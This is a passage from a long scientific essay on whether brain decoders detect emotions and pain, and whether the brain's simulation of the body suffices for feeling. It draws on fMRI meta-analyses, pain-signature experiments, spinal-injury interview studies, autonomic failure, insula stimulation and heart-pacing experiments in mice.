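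In their 2015 meta-analysis, Wager and colleagues tested whether such patterns hold across laboratories. They combined 148 brain-imaging studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness, with 2,159 participants in total. Most published studies list the coordinates of the points where activity was highest. Wager and colleagues modelled each emotion as having a set of typical centres in the brain, with the reported points scattered around them because studies differ and measurements are imprecise. Given the coordinates from a new study, the model uses Bayes' rule to calculate which emotion most likely produced them.

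The model was always tested on a study left out of its training. It identified the emotion in 66% of cases on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was highest for fear, at 86%, and lowest for anger, at 43%. Two more conventional classifiers were right in 35% and 33% of cases.

The studies used different methods for different emotions. Of the fear studies, 90% showed people images and 2% asked them to recall something, compared with 50% and 23% of the sadness studies. A model could therefore have done fairly well by distinguishing looking from remembering. Wager and colleagues checked this by trying to predict the emotion from the methods alone. The best predictor was the type of stimulus, which gave the correct emotion 32% of the time. When they controlled for how each study had caused the emotion, the model's accuracy fell only to 61%. This is good evidence that the average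 pattern for an emotion is not just a product of one laboratory's films.

However, like the program Siegel and colleagues trained on bodily signals, the model classified group averages rather than one person at one moment. The patterns also don't support the idea of a fear centre, since the amygdala was likely to be active in all five emotions and the differences between emotions were spread across the whole brain. Wager and colleagues consider this incompatible with theories that place emotion mainly below the cortex, such as Panksepp's. Panksepp could reply that the cortical differences reflect what people were seeing, remembering and thinking, while the raw feeling arises below the cortex.

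### Two results from 2025

The 2025 preprint *Representational Similarity and Pattern Classification of Fifteen Emotional States* describes a much larger single experiment. Researchers scanned 136 people as they watched 150 film clips and read 150 short scenarios meant to produce 15 states, including fear, horror, awe, craving and a neutral state. During the clips, a decoder could identify all 15 states from activity across the whole brain. The texts had similar effects on what people reported, but brain activity during reading was harder to decode.

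Ding, Muncy and colleagues (2025) reported results from an earlier stage of this work, with 115 people, in *Semantic Space Organization of Fifteen Emotional States Decoded from Task fMRI Data*. The decoder was right 37.2% of the time for films and 16.0% for texts. Both results were well above the 6.7% expected from guessing among 15 states, but the decoder was still wrong most of the time, even for films.

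The gap between films and texts suggests that part of the decoder's success came from what the films showed. Clips meant to cause craving may show similar things, and the visual cortex will respond to them whatever the viewer feels, whereas written scenarios look much alike on the page. The gap could also arise because texts cause a weaker brain response than films, or because people reach the frightening sentence at different times, which would blur the pattern. Training a decoder on the films and testing it on the texts would help separate these explanations.

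The second result comes from *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience* (Westlin, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed data that Horikawa and colleagues published in 2020. Five people each watched 2,196 short, silent clips over eight scanning sessions. The clips were meant to cause 34 kinds of emotion. Horikawa and colleagues reported that they could predict emotion ratings from brain activity and brain activity from the ratings. They also found that when a computer grouped each person's brain maps by similarity, the groups were related to the ratings.

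Westlin and colleagues repeated only the grouping, and made different choices. Horikawa's team had selected the voxels that the emotion ratings predicted best, then told the computer to find 27 groups in everyone, because an earlier study of the ratings had found 27 categories. Both steps made it easier to find groups that matched the ratings. Westlin and colleagues used the whole brain, and used a statistical measure to choose the number of groups for each person, which ranged from 11 to 14. Unlike the original groups, these had almost no relation to the emotion ratings.

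Westlin and colleagues, who include Barrett, take the variation between people as support for her view that an emotion is a varied population of instances. A group from one person shared an average of only 7.3% of its clips with each group from another person, but this low average isn't evidence of disagreement. Even if two people had the same 12 groups, the average would be about 8%, because each group would match one of the other person's groups completely and the remaining 11 not at all. It is more revealing that two of the five people had no group that shared even 40% of its clips with anyone else's.

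It is also unclear what the groups represent. Westlin and colleagues measured how much each variable had in common with the groups, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Emotion ratings averaged 0.014, descriptions of what the clips showed averaged 0.026, and the scanning session averaged 0.19. They regard 0.19 as low too, and the numbers may not be strictly comparable, because a session and a rating are different kinds of variable. Still, the groups were more closely related to the scanning session than to how people felt about the clips. Some of the differences could come from tiredness or how a person lay in the scanner that day.

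Several differences between the preprint and the reanalysis could explain why they seem to contradict each other. The clips are probably not the reason, because both projects took them from a collection that Cowen and Keltner published in 2017.

| | The 15-state preprint | Westlin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People scanned | 136 | 5, each for much longer |
| Emotion categories | 15, fixed in advance | None used in forming the groups |
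| Ratings for comparison | Responses from the participants | Averages from 9 to 17 other people per clip |
| Main question | Can a program find a difference between these categories? | What are the largest differences between one person's brain maps? |

The last row probably matters most. A computer that sorts photographs by overall similarity may separate bright ones from dark ones regardless of who is in them, but a program trained on labelled faces could still recognise the people. A decoder could likewise tell fear from anger by a small but consistent difference in brain activity, even if attention, movement on the screen and the time of day affect the brain more. So the reanalysis doesn't refute the preprint. It also doesn't overturn Horikawa's predictions of the ratings, because Westlin and colleagues did not repeat them.

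It does undermine the stronger claim that the brain sorts its activity into emotional categories without help from the researcher. The preprint offers some support for that claim, because its researchers also grouped the 15 states by how similar their brain patterns were and found clusters that resembled those in people's reports. But they had chosen the categories themselves, and comparing whole categories can conceal large differences between two instances of fear.

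The ratings are a problem for both sides of the argument about the 2020 data, because nobody used the scanned people's own feelings as labels. If a clip of a spider frightened the raters but fascinated a man in the scanner, a decoder that output "fear" would be scored as correct, and one that detected his fascination would be scored as wrong. Westlin and colleagues call for experiments that scan people intensively and also collect their reports of what they felt.

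### A brain signature for pain

Pain is a fairer test of whether a decoder can detect a feeling because researchers can adjust a painful stimulus to each person, ask for a rating seconds later, and reduce the pain with a drug. Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013) did all three in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, which reported four experiments with 114 healthy people.

They trained their decoder on 20 volunteers, using the volunteers' own ratings of heat on the left forearm as labels. The heat had four levels, from harmless warmth at about 41°C to clear pain at about 47°C. The trained decoder, which they called a neurologic signature, was a fixed set of weights across brain areas including the insula, SII, the thalamus, the anterior cingulate cortex and the periaqueductal grey. For volunteers left out of training, it predicted pain on a nine-point scale with an average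 error of about one point.

The researchers then tested the same weights on new people. They scored the signature in two ways. In the first, a response above a threshold counted as pain. In the second, the forced-choice test, they compared two brain maps from one person and labeled the map with the higher response as the more painful condition.

| Comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct in forced choice |
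|---|---|---|---|
| Pain or warmth, original volunteers | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Pain or warmth, new people and a different scanner | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Pain or a photograph of an ex-partner | 85% | 73% | 95% |
| Strong or mild warmth, neither painful | 56% | 100% | 100% |

The second experiment includes the best evidence that the signature tracks pain as well as heat. The signature predicted how much pain people reported even after the researchers accounted for temperature. When the same heat hurt more on one occasion than another, the signature tended to be stronger.

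In the third experiment, 40 people who had recently been through a painful break-up looked at photographs of their former partner. The photographs activated many of the same regions as heat, so overall activity in those regions would not clearly distinguish heartbreak from physical pain. The signature usually distinguished the two, but with the fixed threshold it wrongly detected physical pain in about a quarter of the volunteers as they looked at the photographs.

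The almost perfect forced-choice results are easy to misread. The signature also picked the stronger of two harmless warmths every time, so a higher response doesn't necessarily mean pain. A doctor would usually want to know whether a silent patient is in pain at all, which requires the less accurate threshold test. That test's threshold also needed adjusting for the scanner in the second experiment, and the figures come from averages over many trials. As with the fear detector in the waiting room, a positive result would be less reliable where pain was rare.

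In the fourth experiment, the opioid remifentanil reduced the signature's response by 53% at the drug's peak concentration, whether or not people knew they were receiving it. A measure of pain should fall when a painkiller works, but as with fentanyl in Casey's experiment, this doesn't show that the pattern produces the feeling. If knowing about the drug gave people extra relief, the signature didn't detect it.

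Apkarian (2013), in *A brain signature for acute pain*, called Wager and colleagues' work a strong demonstration that such a signature exists, and thought it raised important questions about what pain is. Wager and colleagues cautioned that they had not validated the signature for clinical pain, and that pain in the internal organs or from other causes might need its own signature.

They also accepted that the signature could not rule out pain in someone whose brain produces pain in an unusual way. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides, but still felt pain, sometimes excessively, according to self-report, facial expression, cries, withdrawal and autonomic measures. The signature relies partly on tissue that this patient no longer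 has. So the signature, like activity in the insula, can't be a criterion of pain for everyone.

### Activity without pain

The opposite failure would be brain activity that indicates pain when the person feels none. Several regions, including the thalamus, insula, secondary somatosensory cortex (SII) and anterior cingulate cortex, respond so regularly to painful stimuli that researchers have called them the "pain matrix". *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals* (Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues, 2016) looked for this activity in two people born unable to feel pain.

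Both had mutations in the SCN9A gene that disabled a sodium channel that nerves outside the brain need to transmit signals of injury. Their sense of touch was intact. The researchers pressed a tip 0.2 mm wide against the back of each person's hand 24 times, for one second each, and did the same to four healthy people of similar age. The two groups rated the sensation about equally strong, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. All four healthy people found it painful, rating the pain 3.2 on average, while the two with the mutations felt no pain.

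Their brains nevertheless showed normal activity in the pain matrix. Salomons and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups across the whole network or in its main regions. The two people's reports are unusually credible because the mutation gives an independent reason to think that the usual signals of injury never reached the brain. This evidence matters because someone who has never felt pain might be unsure what the word means, like the girl who learned to respond to the sight of blood.

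With six people, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. But the main conclusion doesn't require the groups to be identical, because if the pain matrix is clearly active in even one person who feels no pain, its activity isn't enough to establish pain. More likely, these regions respond to any sensation that draws attention. *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks*, a review of research on chronic pain, notes that they respond to painless sensations, and that their activity also depends on novelty, expectation and attention.

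Salomons and colleagues use "pain matrix" and "pain signature" for the same thing, and cite the 2013 experiments among the work they are criticising. But their results are much weaker evidence against the signature itself, because they measured how active the regions were without applying the signature's weights to the pattern within them. Equal overall activity can produce very different scores, as in the example of the two spots. In the break-up experiment, Wager's team had already found that patterns within the insula, SII and anterior cingulate cortex could distinguish heat from heartbreak, although both activated those regions.

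Wager made a related objection in Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*. He said that Salomons and colleagues had not isolated the activity related to pain in the healthy group. In his view, they should have increased the painful stimulus and compared the change in brain activity in people who could feel pain with the change in the pain-free pair. Without this comparison, most of the activity in both groups might be a response to touch, which could hide a smaller response to pain.

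This means the experiment doesn't refute the signature, but we still don't know whether the signature would have passed. The obvious test is to calculate the signature's response in the two people who can't feel pain. It would be impressive if both scored below the threshold and the healthy group scored above it. If the two scored as high as everyone else, the signature would be detecting a strong sensation on the skin rather than pain. Even this test would need care, because the original decoder was trained on responses to heat, while Salomons and colleagues used pressure.

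### Stimulus, concept and feeling

Many of these results don't show whether a decoder has detected a feeling or something that accompanies it. When a woman who is afraid of spiders watches one crawl across a screen, her brain represents the spider and she feels afraid. She may also think of the concept of fear, or recognise the clip as frightening. All three usually happen together, so a decoder trained on such clips could learn any of them and make the same predictions.

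To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which they come apart. They could recruit people who keep spiders as pets as well as people who fear them, show everyone the same clips, and ask each person what she felt. On some trials, they could ask the keepers to judge how frightened most people would be. They could also cause fear without spiders, for example with a story about a medical test. A decoder that detected only one of the three things should then respond as follows:

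| Situation | Spider decoder | Fear-concept decoder | Fear-feeling decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frightened person watches the spider | High | High | High |
| A keeper watches it and enjoys it | High | Low | Low |
| A keeper calmly judges how much it would frighten others | High | High | Low |
| A person is frightened by a story about a medical test | Low | High | High |

The third row matters most because the concept is present without the feeling. The reverse, a feeling without the concept, is harder to produce in adults who can describe the feeling. The first seconds after a breath of carbon dioxide might come close, because the person has not yet had time to think about what is happening.

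There is also a statistical test, similar to the one Wager and colleagues used when they accounted for temperature. For each person *i* and clip *j*, researchers could fit this equation:

decoder score*ᵢⱼ* = *a* + clip effect*ⱼ* + *b* × reported fear*ᵢⱼ* + error*ᵢⱼ*

The clip effect accounts for whatever affects all viewers of a clip equally, including its colours, sounds and reputation for being frightening. If *b* is still clearly above zero, people who report more fear during the *same* clip also get higher scores. A decoder that only recognised spiders would have a *b* of about zero, unless frightened people looked at the spider more closely, so researchers should also track eye movements.

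The researchers would also have to keep the decoder from learning how people give reports. If volunteers rated their fear after every clip, the scan might capture them preparing the answer. The researchers could request ratings after only some randomly chosen clips and change which button means "afraid" between trials. The decoder would also have to pass the tests described for bodily signals, with new people, new situations and other emotions at similar arousal.

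SM would be a harder case even for a decoder that passed all these tests. A convincing fear decoder should give her a low score during a horror film and a high one while she struggles for breath. If both scores were low, researchers would not know whether the decoder had missed her fear because it detects something other than fear, or because she has lost some of the tissue whose activity it was trained on.

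## Can the brain's simulation of the body be enough for feeling?

Months after she met the bear, the hiker remembers it while sitting on her sofa. She feels some of the old fear, though her pulse hardly changes. James's theory has trouble explaining her fear because there is so little bodily change for her to feel. Damasio can explain it with the as-if body loop, in which the brain produces the map of a frightened body without first changing the body. If he is right, people can have feelings that no reading of the heart, skin or hormones would detect.

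### How the as-if body loop works

According to Damasio and Damasio, the loop needs only structures that the brain already has:

1. A sight, thought or memory activates a region that triggers an emotion, such as the amygdala for fear.
2. That region sends signals straight to the regions that map the body, including the insula, SII and SI.
3. Those regions take on a pattern like the one that a real bodily change would have produced.
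4. The person perceives her body as being in that state, although it isn't.

The simulation can come before the bodily change or replace it. A hiker who meets a second bear might therefore begin to feel afraid before her adrenaline rises. The Damasios also think the simulated map need not be accurate, as long as it is clear which kind of emotion it belongs to. Someone reading a brain scan might then have to recognise a rough version of the brain pattern that a real racing heart produces.

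The Damasios say that their evidence was circumstantial when they first proposed the loop. Simulating a bodily state is faster and uses less energy than producing one, and the necessary connections between brain regions exist. The brain also predicts the effects of its own commands in other cases. Before the eyes move, motor regions send a signal to visual regions, which prepare for the shift so that the scene doesn't blur. But people don't see the new scene until their eyes reach it. A brain could likewise predict a racing heart without the person feeling anything.

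The Damasios' later evidence comes from mirror neurons, which Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues found with electrodes in monkeys' brains. Neurons related to hand movements became active when a motionless monkey watched an investigator move his hand. The Damasios argue that a brain that can simulate someone else's body can presumably simulate its own. That is plausible, but these neurons are related to hand and mouth movements, not the state of the heart or gut, and nobody knows whether the monkey felt as if it were moving.

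In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio himself doubted that simulated feelings feel the same as those that come from a real bodily state. He also thought people develop the shortcut of simulating bodily states as they grow up.

### What "enough" could mean

The statement that simulation is enough for feeling could mean any of these:

- **Substitution:** on a particular occasion, the brain can simulate a bodily change that does not happen, and the person has the feeling anyway.
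- **Dependence on history:** the brain can do this only because it has mapped real bodily states in the past.
- **No body needed:** a system that had never had a body could have feelings by simulating one.

A simulated body state could substitute for a real one whether or not the simulation depends on the body's past states. But if it does depend on them, the claim that feeling needs no body is false. The Damasios clearly assert that simulation can substitute for a real body state. They say only that a state should be easier to simulate if it has already occurred, because the same brain regions have mapped it before. This doesn't rule out simulating a new state.

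If a simulation of the body is enough for feeling, a frightened person may show no sign of fear outside her brain, so any test has to examine the brain. Patients whose brains no longer receive signals about changes in the body can also go on having feelings. If feeling required a real bodily change, these patients should stop having feelings, and researchers could look for such patients to check.

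It may also make the theory impossible to refute. If a patient without bodily feedback loses her feelings, Damasio can say that she needed the feedback, and if she keeps them, he can say that her brain simulated it. He can also point to whatever signals still reach her brain through the muscles and blood, as he did in reply to Cannon. In 1951, the psychologist Donald Lindsley had already called the older idea, that bodily feedback produces or strengthens feelings, an "untestable philosophical idea".

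The theory still makes a claim that could turn out false, which is that a feeling requires a body map of some kind. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which activity counts as the map. They could train a decoder on healthy people whose bodies are reacting strongly, using only the regions that map the body, and then apply it unchanged to a patient without feedback. The competing views would predict different results:

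| | Feeling needs a real bodily change | A body map is enough, real or simulated | Feeling doesn't depend on body maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient faces a threat | She feels no fear | She can feel fear | She can feel fear |
| The decoder reads her body maps while she reports fear | The case should not arise | It finds the pattern | It need not find anything |
| Researchers briefly suppress the pattern | The case should not arise | Her fear fades | Her fear continues |

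The test in the last row is the most informative, because a pattern can accompany fear without producing it. It is also the hardest to carry out, since some of the maps are in the brainstem, close to the neurons that keep her awake. If fear continued after researchers suppressed the maps in the cortex, Damasio could still attribute it to the maps in the brainstem, so he would have to say beforehand which maps matter.

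### What a spinal injury disconnects

People with spinal cord injuries come closest to the patients needed to test this argument, and psychologists have studied their emotions for decades. A complete injury in the neck blocks signals to the brain from the skin and muscles below it. It also cuts the brain's control over the sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart, narrow the blood vessels and make people sweat. According to *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, injuries at or above the sixth thoracic segment, in the upper back, disrupt the sympathetic pathways enough to unbalance the autonomic system.

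However, such an injury does not isolate the brain from the body. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so the brain can still sense the heart, lungs and gut, and slow the heart. The nerves of the face and throat are also intact, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. A patient's fear after a neck injury is therefore poor evidence that feeling needs no bodily signals.

Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury explored using functional brain imaging*, showed that part of this system still works. They gave painful shocks to the arms of seven people with spinal cord injuries and seven healthy people. After a shock, the patients' hearts briefly slowed more than the healthy people's did, and the vagus is the nerve that slows the heart. Four of the patients also received shocks to the leg, which they could not feel and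 which caused no detectable change in their brain activity.

### Hohmann's 25 men

George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 male veterans with spinal cord injuries for *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). Five men had injuries at each of five levels, from the neck to the base of the spine. Hohmann asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before his injury and a comparable one from afterwards, and to compare the feelings. If signals from the body strengthen feelings, the feelings of men with higher injuries should have weakened more.

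Their answers about fear followed this pattern closely:

| Level of injury | Greatly decreased | Decreased | No change | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper chest | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower chest | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower back | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Base of the spine | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The three men whose fear had increased all talked about falling. Two walked with crutches and one with an artificial leg, so they had new reasons to be afraid. Twenty of the 25 said they felt less anger than before, and all but one reported less sexual excitement.

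The men's descriptions reveal more than the totals. One man with a neck injury had dropped a cigarette in bed when he was alone and could barely reach it. He knew he could have burned to death, and was surprised that he did not feel afraid. He described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another shouted and swore at injustices because people would otherwise take advantage of him, but said his anger no longer had the same heat. These remarks sound like the cold judgement that remained in James's thought experiment. Hohmann thought the cats Cannon operated on might have been like the shouting man, acting angry without feeling angry.

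One kind of feeling grew stronger. Twenty-three men said they now wept or choked up more easily at farewells, church services and sad films. Hohmann suggested mild depression, or a greater sensitivity that came from adjusting to the injury. The explanation may also be partly bodily, because tears and a lump in the throat depend on nerves that a spinal injury leaves intact. Damasio's view could explain why feelings centred on the head and throat would survive, but not why they became stronger.

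The interviews were open to bias. Hohmann expected feelings to decrease, asked the questions himself and scored the answers, partly by how colourfully a man described the change. A man who picks a "particularly notable" experience from his youth and then any comparable one from recent years will probably find the earlier one more intense, even if he was never injured.

Hohmann also had reason to distrust interviews by outsiders. A researcher called McKelligott had questioned some of the same men a few years earlier, and they reported few changes. They told Hohmann that they had misled McKelligott because they didn't want him to think them odd, whereas Hohmann was "one of us". They may have told Hohmann the truth, or they may have given each interviewer the answer that seemed to suit him.

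### The opposite result

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to repeat the study without these weaknesses. They visited 37 patients at home, and told their interviewers that theories with and without bodily feedback were equally valid. Patients had to find two experiences, one from before the injury and one from after, that matched in both what happened and how much it mattered to them. Only 23 could do this for fear, and 32 for anger.

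The researchers gave patients a list of statements about each experience and counted how many applied, rather than asking for a comparison. Some statements described the body, such as "My hands were shaky". Others, which the researchers called mental, described urges and judgements, such as wanting comfort or having no control over the situation.

| Average number of statements | Before injury | After injury |
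|---|---|---|
| Fear, mental | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Fear, bodily | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Anger, mental | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Anger, bodily | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Only the increase in mental fear was statistically significant. Patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily signs of fear, but their mental fear had not decreased. When asked directly how strong their fear was compared with before, 12 patients said it was stronger, five said it was weaker and 19 said it had not changed. The 14 patients with neck injuries showed no sign of an overall decrease either.

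These results count against the idea that a spinal injury must dull emotion, but the mental statements are a weak measure of feeling. A man can judge that he has no control over a fire, and want someone to help him, while feeling as little fear as the man with the cigarette. James would have expected patients to make such statements even after losing bodily feeling. The patients' direct ratings of how strong their fear was are better evidence because they are about the feeling itself.

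Surprisingly, bodily sensations did not decrease on average. Bermond and colleagues report that some patients described emotional sensations in parts of the body where their injuries should have prevented any feeling, and that two rehabilitation doctors told them such phantom sensations were well known. These reports are the closest the spinal studies come to direct evidence of an as-if body loop, because the patients feel a bodily reaction in a place that can't signal it through the cord. But patients may have inferred the sensation from habit, and reflexes freed from the brain's control can cause stronger sensations elsewhere in the body.

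At the end, the Dutch researchers explained to patients that most theories give bodily feedback a role in emotion. About 20% of the patients then changed their minds about how their own emotions had changed, which makes all of these reports harder to trust. Some people may use their bodies to judge how afraid they are. Bermond and colleagues cite research by Peter Tyrer, who asked healthy volunteers whether they judged their fear by bodily or mental signs, then gave them drugs that imitate some of adrenaline's effects. Only those who went by bodily signs were sensitive to the drugs. If Hohmann had led his men to concentrate on their bodies, one of them could have honestly reported less fear, even if he would have told Bermond's team that nothing had changed.

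### Later studies of spinal injury

Nicotra and colleagues list studies by Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) and Cobos and colleagues (2002) among those that found no impairment on tests of emotion. They also cite Chwalisz's study as evidence that how much patients notice their bodily reactions can affect what they feel. Both could be true if feedback from the body strengthens a feeling without being necessary for it.

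Besides collecting reports, Cobos's team showed patients emotional photographs and recorded their heart rate, sweating and startle reflex. People usually blink harder at a sudden noise while looking at something unpleasant, and the nerves that control blinking leave the brain above the spinal cord. The blink can therefore show whether a patient's brain is treating a picture as unpleasant even when sweating is no longer informative. Like any reflex, though, it can't show that the picture feels unpleasant.

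However, a more recent study by Pistoia and colleagues found that people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotional faces normally but had difficulty assessing their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes, as Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016) report in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*. Recognising fear in a face requires knowing what fear looks like, while rating one's own fear requires some access to the feeling. We would expect this pattern if the injury had affected patients' feelings but not their concepts of emotions, though a patient who is unsure how to rate a feeling may still have it.

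In the experiment with shocks to the arm, Nicotra's team showed people pictures of faces, one of which was followed by a painful shock half the time. The patients learned which face it was. When it appeared without a shock, the healthy people's hearts slowed and the blood vessels in their fingers narrowed. The patients' bodily responses to it did not clearly differ from their responses to a safe face, but their brain responses did. Compared with the healthy group, the patients showed more activity in the periaqueductal grey and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and less in a lower part of the cingulate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

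These patients knew about the threat, and their brains responded to it without the usual bodily reaction. An as-if body loop could explain this, particularly since the periaqueductal grey holds a map of the body. But the periaqueductal grey also helps to control the body and pain, and Nicotra and colleagues think the extra activity reflects a pain system that has become more sensitive since the injury. The experiment shows how the brain handles a threat when the body barely reacts, but not whether the threat felt different.

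Together, the spinal studies make it very unlikely that fear and anger require normal feedback through the spinal cord. They can't show that these feelings survive without any change in the body, because the vagus nerve and the blood still carry signals from the body to the brain in every patient.

### When the autonomic nerves fail

Pure autonomic failure offers a different test. This rare disease damages nerve cells outside the brain that control the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. Patients' bodies hardly react to stress, though they can still move and feel their limbs. The disease usually begins in middle age or later and leaves no obvious damage in the brain, although years of illness may affect it indirectly.

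Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2001) scanned people with this condition during physically and mentally demanding tasks. The patients' activity in the dorsal pons, part of the brainstem, differed from healthy people's whatever the patients were doing. Activity in the cingulate cortex and the inner part of the parietal lobe also differed, depending on the task. Yet the patients' emotional responses were only subtly impaired.

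Simulation could explain why the impairments were subtle, but if it perfectly replaced the missing bodily reactions, we might not expect the patients' brains to show extra activity. At least some of the brain's activity depends on what the body does. The extra activity could also come from the brain sending signals to raise a pulse that no longer responds.

*Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (Heims, Critchley and colleagues, 2004) examined behaviour in the same disease. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, often behave badly towards other people, do poorly on emotional tasks and have weak bodily responses. If the weak responses caused the other problems, people with autonomic failure should have those problems too, but they mostly did not. The researchers found one possible emotional deficit, but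 it was not specific to any one emotion and they thought it needed confirmation.

This is good evidence that people can act sensibly and get on with others without normal autonomic reactions. It is weaker evidence about feeling, because someone could recognise other people's emotions and make careful choices while feeling less than she used to, and researchers would have to ask her to find out.

Heims and colleagues suggest that established habits, perhaps linked to "as if" representations in the brain, may protect patients who fall ill late in life. They could test this by comparing these patients with people whose autonomic nerves failed in childhood. Without that comparison, the suggestion explains why the expected impairment did not appear but does not show that any simulation took place.

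### Phantom pain and insula stimulation

Pain gives clearer evidence that the brain can produce a bodily feeling without the usual bodily cause. Many people who have lost an arm or leg feel pain in the missing limb. An amputee may feel the fingers of her missing hand clenched so tightly that the nails dig into her palm, even though no signal can come from that hand.

Phantom limb pain may still originate outside the brain. The cut nerves form tangled endings, and both these endings and the nerve cells near the spinal cord that once served the limb can fire on their own. The brain would then be receiving a real signal and wrongly attributing it to the missing limb. Blocking the nerves with local anaesthetic relieves the pain in some amputees but not in others. Those who get no relief are better evidence for a source in the brain, provided the anaesthetic did silence the nerves.

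Electrical stimulation of the insula avoids this difficulty. Before surgery for severe epilepsy, doctors sometimes place electrodes in the insula to find where seizures start. When they pass a small current through an electrode in the posterior insula, the patient may report warmth, tingling or pain, often in a particular part of the body. She can feel burning in a hand that nothing has touched. The current might also change her heart rate or breathing, but those changes would not explain why she feels burning in her hand.

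For pain, at least, activity that starts in the brain can be enough on a particular occasion. This supports substitution. The experiment shows what would happen if the brain activated its body maps in this way, but a surgeon supplied the current, so it doesn't show that a frightening thought does so. Feelings can start in the posterior insula but don't require it, since the patient who kept his feelings after losing both insulae must have produced them some other way.

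This is harder to extend to fear. A patient who feels burning in her hand can point to where it burns, and the doctor can see that the hand is unharmed. If stimulation makes a patient afraid, she may be feeling a simulated bodily state, reacting to a real change in her heart, or afraid of what the doctor is doing to her. Researchers could separate these possibilities by recording the body throughout and sometimes only pretending to switch on the current.

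### Speeding up a mouse's heart

If the brain can simulate bodily states, the real body might make no difference to emotion. Hsueh and colleagues (2023) tested this by controlling the hearts of mice. They used a virus to give heart muscle cells a light-sensitive protein, then fitted each mouse with a vest that shone pulses of light through its chest. Each pulse triggered a heartbeat. This let them speed up the heart without frightening the mouse or giving it a drug such as adrenaline, which affects many organs.

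A faster heartbeat made the mice more cautious when there was some danger. In mazes with exposed and sheltered areas, they spent less time in the open. When pressing a lever for water occasionally brought a shock, they pressed it less. When there was no risk of shock, the faster heartbeat had little effect on how much they pressed. The mice also didn't avoid a chamber where the researchers had made their hearts race, so the pacing did not seem to be unpleasant in itself.

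Pacing also increased activity in the posterior insula, and when the researchers inhibited this region, the faster heart no longer made the mice so cautious. This is stronger evidence than a scan because the researchers intervened in both the heart and the brain. It supports a route from the heart through the insula to defensive behaviour, and so a causal role for the body loop.

The behaviour does not establish that the mice felt anxious. LeDoux would see a change in a defensive circuit, and Panksepp would probably see a change in feeling. The experiment shows that a faster heart can contribute to caution, but not that caution requires one. The same racing heart had different effects depending on how dangerous the place was, which is a problem for the waiting-room wristband. Schachter and Singer made a similar prediction about people in 1962, and the mouse experiment supports it better than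 their own experiment did.

### A brain that always predicts

Damasio thinks the brain simulates the body as a shortcut in certain circumstances and otherwise maps the body as it is. Anil Seth (2013) and Barrett and Simmons (2015) think the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive from the heart, lungs and gut, and uses the real signals to correct the prediction, so it never simply maps the body. Seth holds that a feeling depends on the brain's best guess about what is causing these signals. Barrett and Simmons propose that the cortical regions that regulate the body also send the predictions, and that the insula compares them with the incoming signals.

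A simple formula shows how such a correction could work:

estimate = prediction + *w* × (signal − prediction)

*w* = reliability of the signal / (reliability of the signal + reliability of the prediction)

Suppose the brain of the hiker on her sofa predicts a pulse of 120 because she is thinking about the bear, while the signals from her heart correspond to 80. If the prediction and the signals are equally reliable, *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is 100. If the signals are much more reliable and *w* is 0.9, the estimate is 84, close to the truth. If no signals arrive, *w* is 0 and the estimate stays at 120. (The brain presumably doesn't count in beats per minute, but the logic is the same for whatever it does represent.)

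On this view, bodily feelings always contain some simulation, and signals from the real body limit how far it can go. Without those signals, the brain's prediction would go uncorrected, so feeling should not disappear. A patient whose nerves reliably carry signals of a calm heart should also feel less afraid than one whose nerves carry no signals, because only the first patient's brain receives evidence against its prediction. If the as-if body loop can simply bypass the body, there is no obvious reason to expect this difference.

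Beta-blockers come close to testing this, because they slow the heart without cutting its nerves. Bermond and colleagues note that these drugs reduce the feeling of fear in people with anxiety disorders but mostly have no effect on healthy people. A predictive account could explain the difference if anxious people give more weight to signals from the heart. However, some beta-blockers also enter the brain and could reduce fear there.

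Pure autonomic failure is a harder case for the predictive view. The disease mainly affects the nerves that carry commands to the organs, and appears to spare many of those that carry signals back. The patients' brains should therefore receive evidence that the body has not reacted, and their feelings should be clearly weaker than other people's. But Critchley's team found only subtle impairments. Barrett and Simmons could explain this, because they think the regions that send predictions respond only weakly to correction, which amounts to a small *w*.

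But the account can fit almost any result if researchers choose *w* after seeing the data. They could attribute strong feelings without bodily feedback to the brain relying on its prediction, and weak feelings to it relying on the body. To test the account, they would need to estimate *w* separately, for example from how quickly a person notices an unexpected change in her heartbeat, and then predict how much her fear will change when they slow her heart.

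### Does simulation depend on having had a body?

Almost everyone in these studies had decades of ordinary bodily feelings before an injury or illness. If their brains were simulating the missing states, they could draw on that experience. The results therefore don't show whether simulation depends on a history of real bodily states.

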